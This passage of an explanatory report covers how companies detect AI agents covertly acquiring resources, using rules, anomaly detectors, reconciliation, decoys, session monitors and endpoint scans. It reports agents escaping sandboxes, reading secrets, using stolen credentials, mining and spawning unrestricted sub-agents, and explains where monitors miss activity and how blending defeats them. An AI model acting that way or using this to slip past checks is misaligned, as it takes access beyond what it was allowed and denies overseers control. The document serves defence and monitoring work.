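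Requiring both signals makes the team miss more bad sessions, because both fire in only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of them. If the team investigated whenever either signal fired, it would catch 99 per cent of bad sessions but have about 200 false alarms a day, and precision would drop to 0.5 per cent.

The 89 per cent figure also depends on the two signals being independent, and real signals rarely are. When a team starts a new project, its agents may use unfamiliar tools and larger machines, which can trigger both a detector for unusual behaviour and a detector for unusual spending. Suppose the second signal fires in 10 per cent of the innocent sessions that the first has already flagged, instead of 0.1 per cent. It then multiplies the odds by only 9, and precision falls to 7.5 per cent, with ten false alarms a day.

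Two signals work best together when their errors have different causes. A missing link in the provenance log would combine well with a behaviour detector, because the age of a company's keys has little to do with whether an agent is using unfamiliar tools.

Evidence can also build up over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for a calculated period after a signal to see whether more follow. In its simulations, a simple version of this policy did better than acting after a fixed number of signals. Waiting is reasonable for a surplus machine that costs a few dollars an hour, but much riskier for credentials, given that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in the hours after the July 19 alert.

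### What company security teams report

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99 per cent in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, mostly in Britain and in the security industry, so the study is better evidence about how analysts think than about how common false alarms are.

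In the interviews, analysts also used "false positive" for two kinds of alarm. In some, the detector is wrong about the activity. One company sold a product whose name matched a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on its database. But analysts attributed most false positives to benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate business reason. One team investigated a burst of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

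Many alarms about agents would probably have benign triggers too, such as when a rule that flags new machines flags one that is needed.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from one US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only about 0.01 per cent were associated with successful attacks, while 49 per cent were benign triggers and at least 27 per cent were failed attacks. The centre had between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and a security team of nine, though from 2020 an automatic system handled some of the alerts.

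Even 0.01 per cent of 115 million alerts is more than 11,000, and there were only 11 successful attacks in the period. In one attack, the intruder's password attempts alone set off 1,069 alerts, but four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from network alerts at all. The centre is unusually open to outside connections, so an ordinary company might have fewer failed attacks in its logs.

The field test closest to the found credential is in *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system for detecting intruders who move between a company's machines. The system links logins into paths and searches for those in which a user switches to another person's credentials and then reaches a machine that the user had not accessed in the past month. When the logs don't show clearly whether a switch took place, Hopper ranks the paths by how unusual they are and flags only the most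 unusual, up to a daily limit on alerts that the security team sets.

Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on 13 months of logins at the storage company Dropbox. The data included 326 simulated attacks that they added and one attack carried out by Dropbox's own security testers. With a budget of five unclear paths a day, Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5 per cent) and raised 3,560 false alarms, about nine a day. An earlier detector that looked for unusual logins raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to find the same number of attacks.

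At ten minutes each, nine alarms a day would take one analyst an hour and a half. The only known attack in the data was the testers' exercise, so in actual use the analyst would have seen one real case and 3,560 false alarms over those 13 months. That precision is far below what Axelsson thought people would tolerate. A small team could still handle the work, provided that it kept checking each alarm carefully after thousands of false ones.

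Hopper's false alarm rate also depends heavily on which logins are counted. Ho and colleagues report a rate of 0.12 per cent for the 2.9 million logins left after they filtered out routine ones. Across all 714 million logins, the same alarms come to about 1 in 200,000.

Many of the false alarms had the same few causes. Administrators setting up laptops at a remote office accounted for 41.5 per cent of the alarms about clear credential switches, roughly 920 in all. Wrong information about machines or their owners caused half of the 18 missed attacks. Better records would therefore have helped with both kinds of error.

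Hopper would need changes before it could monitor agents. It is designed to detect a human intruder moving between machines manually, and it filters out routine automated logins and many logins to approved service accounts, which are the accounts agents normally use. Checking for a credential switch and unfamiliar access together could work well for agents, but Hopper's 94.5 per cent detection rate can't be applied to them.

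Combining weak alerts has produced even better results elsewhere. Roelofs et al. (2024) report that their model found all 592 attacks in data from a company with more than 50,000 employees, with two false positives. A company monitoring its agents would have far fewer than 592 known covert acquisitions to test a model on.

### Measurements on AI agents

The most useful recent figures come from "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic built it partly because its agents had done more than their users intended. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

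According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's March figures, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The first of the classifier's two stages had a false alarm rate of 8.5 per cent on its own and missed 6.6 per cent of the cases. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses.

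At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the example fleet would have 40,000 false alarms a day if the classifier judged every call. No company could investigate that many, but in auto mode it doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. A false alarm then causes a short delay, so a control that only blocks a call is practical with many more false alarms than one that calls in an analyst.

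These rates can vary widely with the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes an outside test with 128 scenarios about maintaining software systems, which varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do. The classifier missed 81 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Another Claude model assigned the labels, with some human checks, so they may contain errors.

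In the same test, 55 per cent of the blocked actions were harmful, a figure that high only because 142 of the 253 actions tested were harmful. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case, a detector of failed agent runs whose precision was at least 97 per cent on test data in which 87 per cent of the runs had failed. One version caught 63 per cent of failures at a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. By the paper's calculation, that version's precision would be 25 per cent if one run in 20 failed, and 6 per cent if one in 100 did.

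According to figures OpenAI published, as reported by IT Brief UK, its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. It raised none at the highest severity. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The false alarm rate at moderate severity must therefore have been below 1 in 10,000 sessions, at least ten times lower than in the example fleet.

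The monitor also flagged every session that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the monitor's detection rate for covert acquisitions is still unknown.

### When the base rate is unknown or jumps

All these calculations need a base rate, and nobody has a good estimate of it for covert acquisitions by agents. Estimating it from random checks would take a lot of work. If a team checks *n* random sessions and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the base rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish that it is below 1 in 100,000, the team would have to check about 300,000 sessions, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

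The false alarm rate is much easier to measure. Since almost all sessions are innocent, it is close to the share of sessions that raise an alarm on an ordinary day. A team can therefore plan its workload without knowing the base rate, though it can't predict how many alarms will be real.

A more serious objection is that the base rate may not be stable. Human intruders mostly act separately, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions. If a fault leads one copy to take resources it shouldn't, many others may do so on the same day, much as about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents came to use the same message board in July. The session monitor from the example would behave like this:

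| Bad sessions among 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |

When many agents share a fault, each alarm is more likely to be real, but there are too many to check. After months in which 99 alarms out of 100 were false, the team may dismiss a sudden rise as the result of a software update and add an exclusion. Sometimes they would be right, because an update can change the innocent behaviour of every agent at once.

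The team can find out whether a rise in alarms reflects real cases by checking five alarms at random. If 47 per cent of the alarms are real, the sample will include at least one real case 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent of the time if only 0.9 per cent are real. The check takes less than an hour, so it would be sensible to require it before anybody adds an exclusion in response to a rise.

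AI models can save analysts time by checking the alarms first. *CORTEX* (2025) cites systems that close harmless alarms automatically, reportedly with large savings and few missed attacks. But Bayes' rule also applies to the checking model, so most of the alarms it passes on can still be false. If it correctly dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, the session monitor's 100 false alarms a day fall to five and its precision rises to about 15 per cent, while the overall detection rate falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent.

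The loss could be larger if the triage model tends to misjudge the same sessions as the detector. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier work that calls triage tools "end of pipe" solutions because they process alarms without reducing how many are raised. If a rule raises hundreds of alarms because nobody has recorded which machines a task may use, recording that permission prevents those alarms, so neither a person nor a model has to judge them.

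## Choosing detectors for calls, sessions and accounts

Recording what each task may use settles many cases in advance. To catch the rest, a company needs detectors, which differ mainly in what they read. Some read single calls, some read whole sessions, and others check bills, inventories or the programs running on a laptop. A session gives far more context than a single call but takes much more work to read.

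### Fixed rules for sensitive calls

A fixed rule describes a kind of log entry and raises an alarm whenever one appears. For agents that work in a cloud account, a security team might start with these:

- An agent's identity creates a key, a user account or a role.
- A machine starts with a role that the agent may not attach, or receives such a role later.
- Anyone switches off logging or narrows what it covers.
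- A call comes from the agents' network addresses but uses a credential that the company never gave to an agent.

Rules like these suit actions that an agent's normal work never requires. A build agent may start machines all day, but it has no reason to create user accounts, so every alarm about a new account is worth checking. The rule about network addresses would catch the build agent's call with the other team's key, even if that team creates machines every day. This rule works only if the agents have addresses that no person or ordinary program shares.

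Rules take little compute to run, and a team can easily test one by making the forbidden call from a test account and checking whether the alarm arrives. An analyst who receives the alarm also knows exactly what triggered it, which is not true of most learned detectors.

The surplus machine is much harder to catch this way, because its log entry can look the same as one for a machine the agent needs, and the agent may still be within its limits.

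Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date as services and permissions change, which *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes as expensive and prone to error. Rules can miss anything their writers didn't think of. For example, ROME's mining needed no new machine or key, so none of the four rules above would have fired.

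### Comparing an agent with its past and its peers

An anomaly detector flags activity that differs from normal, as the learned provenance detectors do, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. It can compare an agent's activity with the agent's own history or with the activity of its peers, meaning other agents that do similar work.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why companies used so few of the many anomaly detectors that researchers had published for network attacks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but a detector for new attacks usually has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect.

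Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that a shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, while a false security alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies a great deal when nothing is wrong. And an unusual event isn't necessarily harmful, so the analyst still has to find out what the alarm means. They called this last problem the semantic gap. They advised giving a detector a narrow job and understanding why it works, rather than looking for anomalies in general.

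An accounts clerk does roughly the same work every month, but an agent may repair a website on Monday and analyse sales data on Tuesday, using different tools, files and machines. If a detector compares an agent's activity with only a short history, each new task looks unusual. With a longer history, fewer tasks look unusual, but the history includes so many kinds of activity that a covert acquisition may not stand out.

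Comparing agents with their peers helps when many of them do the same job. Suppose a team's agents run 200 builds in a month. In 189 of them the agent uses one machine, in ten it needs a second because memory runs out, and in one it starts a surplus machine. Flagging every build with two machines gives eleven alarms, of which one is real. The detector could pick out the real one if it could also check whether the build had succeeded before the second machine started, but that information is in the session log, not the provider's log.

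Comparing an agent with its peers doesn't reveal a fault they all share. Once about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were using the message board, an agent that used it would have looked fairly typical.

Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike ran one of the few tests of anomaly detection on real control-plane logs, using AWS logs from five organisations. Their model treats each log entry as a link between an account and a resource, and learns to predict which links are likely. They trained it on real links and on invented ones between accounts and resources that had no recorded contact. It then flags new entries with a low predicted likelihood.

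The researchers had to correct for bad behaviour in the training data. If an account made many refused requests during the training period, the model would learn to treat refusals as normal. They therefore set it to assign refused requests a low probability, however often they occurred.

The model raised about one alert an hour, where a set of expert-written rules had produced thousands, and it found about ten times as many events of medium or higher risk. At ten minutes each, 24 alerts a day would take an analyst four hours, which is manageable for a large company. But a detector can always reduce its alerts by missing more threats, and Nandan and colleagues can't say how many real threats the model missed because they judged only the events that one method or the other had flagged.

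Organisations routinely create new resources, and the model's first version produced bursts of false alerts when they did. The researchers added a second model of the data to deal with this, but a change that makes new resources less suspicious could also hide a surplus machine. They also discarded every log entry that did not name its resource in one particular field, so a company that copies the method should first check that its entries for new machines and keys have that field.

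Anomaly detection looks more promising for agents with fixed routines. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines the order and content of an agent's tool calls, which a company can record without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. In one example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. The detector first checks whether the calls come in a familiar order, such as looking up symptoms before choosing a department. It then checks whether the calls make sense together, and would flag an agent that sent someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

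They tested it on this kind of healthcare work and on company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sequences for each, and the F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. Those are good results, but the researchers built the test themselves and made 19 per cent of the sequences abnormal, far more than a company should expect in practice. A detector that learned the usual order of calls would probably raise many more false alarms on a coding agent, whose steps vary more from task to task than a purchasing agent's.

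### Matching bills and inventories to tasks

Reconciliation means checking one set of records against another. Here, a program lists the existing machines, keys and accounts and checks whether each one has an approved task. It flags any that don't, and any whose task has ended. It doesn't need to judge whether the agent behaved strangely.

So it has a good chance of catching the surplus machine, as long as the engineer closes the build task promptly and the machine is still running.

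The program's chance of finding a short-lived machine depends on how often it runs. If it checks every *T* hours, it has an *L*/*T* chance of finding a machine that exists for *L* hours, where *L* is less than *T*. A daily check would find a three-hour machine one time in eight, while an hourly check would always find it. The program can also search the control-plane log for creation entries, which remain after the agent has deleted the machine.

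Bills are much less sensitive. A machine that costs 20 cents an hour adds $4.80 a day, which is less than 0.05 per cent of a daily bill of $10,000 and too little for anyone to notice in the total. Labelling every machine with its task when it starts helps, because the company can then look for spending with no label or with the label of a finished task. Large acquisitions, such as a cluster of GPUs, stand out even in a coarse bill.

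During the break-in at OpenAI's package store, an agent used a stolen administrator credential to create a lasting user account on June 26. Responders found an unauthorised account only on July 5. A daily comparison of the store's accounts with those that staff had approved could have exposed the new account by June 27. OpenAI also found unauthorised storage areas and add-ons that let the agents run commands, so the comparison should cover a system's settings and add-ons as well as its users. Agents with administrator control might have altered the list that the store returned, so it is safer to keep an independent copy of the records of account creation.

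Most false alarms come from engineers who start machines by hand, forget to close tasks or leave test accounts behind. The first reconciliation in a large company will probably find far more of these cases than covert acquisitions, but fixing them saves money and makes the next check easier.

An account with an outside service won't appear in the cloud inventory, although a card payment or a confirmation email may reveal it. Reconciliation also doesn't detect a new use of an approved resource, such as ROME's mining.

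### Decoys in the agent's path

A decoy is a fake credential or system with no legitimate use, so any use of it is a strong signal. A company might put a false cloud key in a configuration file and raise an alarm when somebody tries to use it. Reading the file should not trigger the alarm, because an agent may have good reasons to open it.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether AI agents fall for decoys. In the first test, a small model attacked a practice service that contained several decoys and one real key, which a debugging page exposed by mistake. The agent ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the protected records in six requests, so it had no need to explore further.

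Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been, and compared three versions of the service in 20 sessions each:

| Version of the service | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The page exposes a real key | 20 | 0 |
| The page no longer exists | 0 | 0 |
| The page exposes a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from removing the real key. The decoy identified the client that was trying to use a stolen key, which the service without the page could not do. In the one session where the decoy failed, the agent read the page but then presented a different, invalid credential.

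These tests used two small models, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, and the instructions for the 60 sessions told the agent which pages to try. Larger models may behave differently. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that some attacking agents can also recognise and avoid decoys.

A later test with several agents at once produced the most useful result for a company that monitors its own agents. One legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still went to the debugging page, used the key it found there and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Ghifiardi counts the first case as a false alarm because the decoy was meant to catch attackers. For detecting covert resource acquisition, the alarm was correct because the agent had used a credential that nobody had given it.

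In the build example, the other team should remove its real key from the configuration file and could leave a decoy key there instead. An agent that uses the decoy reveals itself without gaining access to anything. The team should document the decoy somewhere that agents can't read, or an engineer may waste time trying to make it work.

When a decoy raises an alarm, operators still need to find out what happened. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a decoy storage area on AWS connected to an AI agent that investigates whoever touches it. The investigating agent fully reconstructed nine of ten scripted intrusions, including the identity and key behind each action. Reports took four to five minutes, much of it a waiting period that the operator can change. In the tenth intrusion, the intruder paused for 20 minutes and the system treated the two halves as separate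 incidents.

Much of a decoy's appeal is that it limits the cost of investigations. In an account with a million log entries a day, a detector that flags one in 10,000 would start 100 investigations a day, and more as the account grew. With a decoy, the number depends only on how often somebody touches it. Manivannan and Alharthi calculated this difference but did not measure it. They also scored the reports themselves and did not compare the system with a simpler method, so the nine successes don't show that the investigating agent was better than, say, a program that fills in a standard report.

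Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend public funding for decoys designed to attract attacking agents, and want operators of existing decoys to start collecting data on such agents. This is sensible, but it is only a proposal. Decoys also can't detect an agent that never touches one. The build agent, for example, could start a surplus machine every day without touching a false key.

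### Models that review actions and sessions

A language model can read a session and judge whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. This is the only kind of detector that routinely uses the reason for a call as well as the call itself.

Many controls on agents check each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found this inadequate for its long-running model. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the task's public instructions, which said to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted its work publicly. Submitting code to GitHub is normal for a coding agent, so a reviewer would need to have read the earlier instruction to know that it was wrong here.

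This is why OpenAI's newer monitor follows the whole session. If it pauses a session over a false alarm, the user can let the work continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions.

One of the actions this monitor missed in OpenAI's replay test was the model starting another coding session inside its own, in a mode that skips the usual approvals, although the task did not require that mode. OpenAI judged this low-severity, but it is a clear example of an agent obtaining another agent with unnecessarily few restrictions, and a company concerned about resource acquisition might want to know about it.

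In the several weeks since it restored access to the model, OpenAI has seen no serious evasion of its safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would rely partly on the same monitor to detect any evasion.

Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product, checks actions before they run. When an agent requests a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model reviews the call and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran the system on some of the sessions from the Hugging Face break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Stopping one action early might also have prevented many later ones, because the agents built on each other's discoveries.

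Because the review is limited to elevated permissions, the call that creates the surplus machine may go ahead without review if the company already lets the build agent create machines without asking. A company can close this gap by requiring review of every call that acquires something, whatever the agent's permissions.

OpenAI also says that its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the test sessions as unsafe. This is weaker evidence because the test asked the agents to hack, so the filters would also have flagged agents that did what the test required and stayed inside the sandbox.

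The replay and the auto-review test both used sessions in which OpenAI already knew that agents had misbehaved, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for this behaviour. Neither test gives a false alarm rate or shows how the reviewers would handle a new kind of acquisition. A better test would mix a few staged acquisitions into thousands of ordinary sessions without telling the people who tune the monitor which sessions contain them.

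Reading a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Session review costs more than the other detectors. Suppose the fleet from the earlier example runs 100,000 sessions a day, each with 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and the reviewing model costs $1 per million tokens. Reading every session once would cost $5,000 a day. If the monitor rereads the session from the beginning each time another tenth is complete, it processes 5.5 times as much text, which would cost $27,500 a day unless the provider charges less for text the model has already processed.

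Reviewing only sessions in which the agent acquires something would be far cheaper. If agents make 5,000 calls a day that acquire something, reading each of those sessions once would cost at most $250 a day. The longest sessions are also worth reviewing, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board the longer they worked. A random sample of the remaining sessions would give some idea of what this selection misses.

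Models can also sort alerts from other security tools. A model doing this at Hugging Face helped expose the July intrusion without access to the agents' sessions. Unlike OpenAI's replay, this happened during a real incident, but one success is not enough to estimate how many intrusions the system misses or how many false alarms it raises.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the intruder's recorded actions, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own servers. Anyone who plans to use a model for triage should check beforehand that it will process such logs.

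A reviewing model might also mistake text in the records it reads for an instruction. The person or agent making a call chooses some of the text in a cloud log, such as file names. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields that the provider writes from those that the caller can choose, and clearly marking the caller's text as data. Their prototype does this only in part.

### Agents that nobody registered

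All the methods so far assume that the company knows which agents it has. But employees install coding assistants or write small agents, and an approved agent may start another. The company can't compare these agents with a task record if it never created one for them.

An endpoint detector looks for such agents on the laptops and workstations where they run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built one for Windows and argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent. An agent typically keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software. Their detector therefore also tries to identify the service, using a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of AI services. It combines this with evidence from settings, installed programs and recent activity.

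The test of the new detector covered 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, with five runs of each. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which did the same things as an agent but connected to an ordinary service. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three twins and one software installation. The new detector flagged none of the harmless programs. It found ten of the agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs.

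Nine harmless programs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 28 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Canale and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors.

Timing is a bigger weakness. The detector scans once an hour and each scan takes about 154 milliseconds, so it misses an agent that starts and finishes between scans. An agent that connected only now and then appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. If each hourly scan had the same independent chance of finding that agent, at least one scan would find it about 98 per cent of the time if it worked for eight hours, and 38 per cent if it worked for one.

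For AI services that share network addresses with other websites, the detector relies on a temporary record of recent name lookups. In the tests, that record lasted no more than five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open. Continuous monitoring would miss fewer of these agents but would collect more information about the employee. The detector also missed an agent running in a separate Linux environment on the same computer and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

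When the detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. This suits employees who didn't know they had to register a tool. It is less useful when another agent started the agent, since there may be no person at the computer to read the notice. A second session of an approved tool may not look suspicious, because the catalogue identifies the tool but not the task it is being used for.

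### Detectors for the three machines

The table shows how these detectors apply to the build agent from the opening example, assuming the company keeps a record of approved tasks and gives each agent its own identity and network address. The detectors should not raise an alarm for the machine the agent needs.

| Detector | Needed machine | Surplus machine | Found credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No alarm if it is within the agent's limits | Miss it if it is within the limits | Catch the other team's key when a call comes from the agent's address |
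| Anomaly detection | May raise a false alarm if builds rarely need a bigger machine | May catch it if builds rarely start machines so late | May catch it if the account's calls differ from its usual ones |
| Reconciliation | No alarm while the task is open | Catches it if it is still running after the task closes | Catches the new machine if the other team has no matching task |
| Decoys | No alarm | Miss it | Catch the agent only if the key is a decoy |
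| Review before a call | Should allow it, because the build has run out of memory | May not see the call if the agent already has permission | Can catch it if the reviewer sees where the key came from |
| Review of the session | Should allow it for the same reason | Has the best chance, because the build had already succeeded | Can catch it if the session shows the agent reading or using the key |
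| Model-based triage | May dismiss another detector's false alarm | Needs a signal from another detector | Can connect weak signals from both teams' logs |
| Endpoint detector | No alarm about the machine | Misses it | Misses the key, but may find an unregistered agent that used it |

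## When unwanted activity looks like normal activity

Most of these detectors miss the surplus machine because, in the records they read, it looks like a machine the agent needs. Blending occurs when unwanted activity resembles normal activity so closely that a detector can't separate the two well. An agent can blend in without intending to, as a build agent does because starting machines is its job. Blending can also be deliberate. Since 2002, researchers have repeatedly shown that activity shaped to look normal can defeat several kinds of detectors, including provenance-based ones.

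### The most that any detector can catch

Suppose a detector reads one kind of record, such as control-plane log entries. Let *P* give the probability of each possible record when the activity is unwanted, and *Q* the probability when it is normal. The detector flags some set of records, *A*. Its detection rate *d* is then *P*(*A*), and its false alarm rate *f* is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap that any choice of *A* could produce:

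TV(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets *A*.

The distance is 0 if normal and unwanted activity leave the same records equally often, and 1 if they never leave the same record. Since no detector can do better than the largest gap,

*d* − *f* ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) gives this as a known result in the theory of hypothesis testing. The limit is not specific to agents. For example, *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software that tries to recognise AI-written text in students' work.

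When the distance between normal and unwanted activity is 0.05, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent can catch at most 5.1 per cent of unwanted activity. A detector that catches 90 per cent would have to flag at least 85 per cent of normal activity. In the example fleet, which has one bad session a day, a session monitor with a 5.1 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate would find a bad session about every 20 days, among roughly 2,000 false alarms.

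Many detectors can't catch even 5.1 per cent of covert acquisitions. Suppose 10 per cent of the log entries from normal work and 15 per cent of those from covert acquisitions are for large machines, and the entries are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.05. Flagging every large machine gives a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, which is far too high. The team could lower it to 0.1 per cent by flagging only one large machine in a hundred, but would then catch 0.15 per cent of the covert acquisitions.

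The distance is also 0.05 if 5 per cent of covert acquisitions create a user account, which normal work never does, and the rest look normal. But here a fixed rule that flags every new account catches that 5 per cent with no false alarms. A company should therefore look for rare actions that normal work never includes before trying to measure slight differences in common ones.

A monitor can learn more from several observations than from one. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula, accurate to within constant factors, for how the distance grows over many independent observations. With 20 independent acquisitions, the distance in the user-account example rises from 0.05 to 0.64, because at least one of the 20 will probably create an account. In the large-machine example, it rises only to about 0.27. This growth is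 one reason to judge whole sessions. However, calls in one session are rarely independent, and an agent that starts a single surplus machine gives the monitor only one observation.

Measuring the distance for real covert acquisitions requires a good sample of them. Testing a detector can still put a minimum on it, because the distance must be at least that detector's *d* − *f*. NodLink's results on the cryptocurrency attack put the minimum for that server's records at about 0.68. Orthrus caught almost none of the same attack, even though the attack had not blended in. A less cautious threshold or a better detector could have found more of it.

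A poor result doesn't give a maximum in the same way, because it may mean either that the activity blends in or only that the detector is bad.

### Adding records and narrowing normal work

The bound depends on which logs are examined. If control-plane entries have the same distribution for needed and surplus machines, the distance in that log is zero, and no algorithm can use that log alone to tell needed machines from surplus ones. But the session log records whether the build had succeeded. Suppose it had succeeded in 2 per cent of cases where the agent needed a machine and 95 per cent of cases where it started a surplus one. With both logs, the distance is at least 0.93.

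Adding a record can never reduce the distance, but it doesn't always increase it. *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014) lists both properties. The distance stays the same if the new record depends on the old one in the same way for normal and unwanted activity. For example, a second copy of the control-plane log adds nothing, and neither does a risk score that a new model calculates from that log. Before paying for another source of data, a company should check whether it contains information that the existing logs can't supply.

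A monitor can't detect covert acquisitions in traffic it never receives. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If covert acquisitions were equally common in the rest of the traffic, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of those in the traffic it received would catch about 68 to 85 per cent overall. Covering the missing traffic might then help more than improving the detector.

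A company can also change what counts as normal. In the large-machine example, it could allow build agents to start only standard machines unless an engineer approves an exception. Unapproved large machines would disappear from normal work, so the 15 per cent of covert acquisitions that use them would stand out. The distance would rise from 0.05 to 0.15 without any change to the log. An agent might respond by starting only standard machines, but it would get less computing power from each one. The rule would also delay builds that need a large machine.

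### What governments advise about misuse of legitimate tools

Security teams faced this problem before AI agents came into use. Some intruders use the administrative tools already installed on a victim's systems instead of bringing malicious software, which is known as living off the land. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, worked with other American agencies and international partners to publish a guide to detecting these intruders. State-sponsored groups from China and Russia had used the approach to keep access to critical infrastructure. CISA's own red teams, which attack networks with permission to test them, had also used it, and defenders rarely detected these teams.

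In many of those tests, the organisation had no baseline record of normal activity, so its analysts couldn't tell what was unusual. Other organisations had more alerts than anyone could work through. Automated programs made this worse, because service accounts and scanners regularly perform highly privileged actions that look suspicious. A fleet of agents would add much more of this activity.

CISA's guide advises organisations to keep baselines of their software, accounts and network traffic, with particular attention to privileged accounts. An administrator's baseline covers their usual tools, commands, working hours and machines, and the order in which things normally happen. For an automated program, the guide recommends predictable limits on when it runs, which machines it connects and which accounts it can affect. This is realistic for an agent that processes invoices every night, but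 a company would have to set much of a coding agent's baseline task by task.

A baseline also has to change as normal work changes, and it may come to include unwanted activity. A baseline that learned automatically from the traffic of OpenAI's package store in June could have treated the agents' notes as normal. Someone who knows what the agents are for should approve changes to the baseline.

The person who can tell whether activity is normal may not be on the security team. The guide criticises organisations whose security staff work separately from the people who run the systems, because those staff then can't establish what normal behaviour is. Investigations in large organisations can take several months, while the intruder gains more access. With AI agents, the engineers who assign the tasks are the ones who know whether it makes sense for an agent to use a second machine.

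The advice on logging is more specific. Default settings rarely capture enough, so organisations should record:

- every control-plane operation, including requests that only read information, and every login;
- the full text of commands typed on machines;
- activity in cloud services that the organisation has available but doesn't use.

Logs for services that no approved task uses are easy to overlook. They should be almost empty, so any new entry deserves attention. The guide also recommends sending logs to a separate, append-only central store. Staff should regularly check that events still reach the store and trigger alerts, because a software update can break this without anybody noticing.

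To reduce noise, organisations should choose a small set of administrative tools and block all others or raise an alert when they are used. They should also avoid giving a tool blanket permission merely because administrators use it. CISA's red teams often found exceptions of this kind that were much too broad.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Releases Guide to Combat Living Off the Land Attacks* describes a related guide from the US National Security Agency on event logging in cloud services, company networks, mobile devices and industrial systems.

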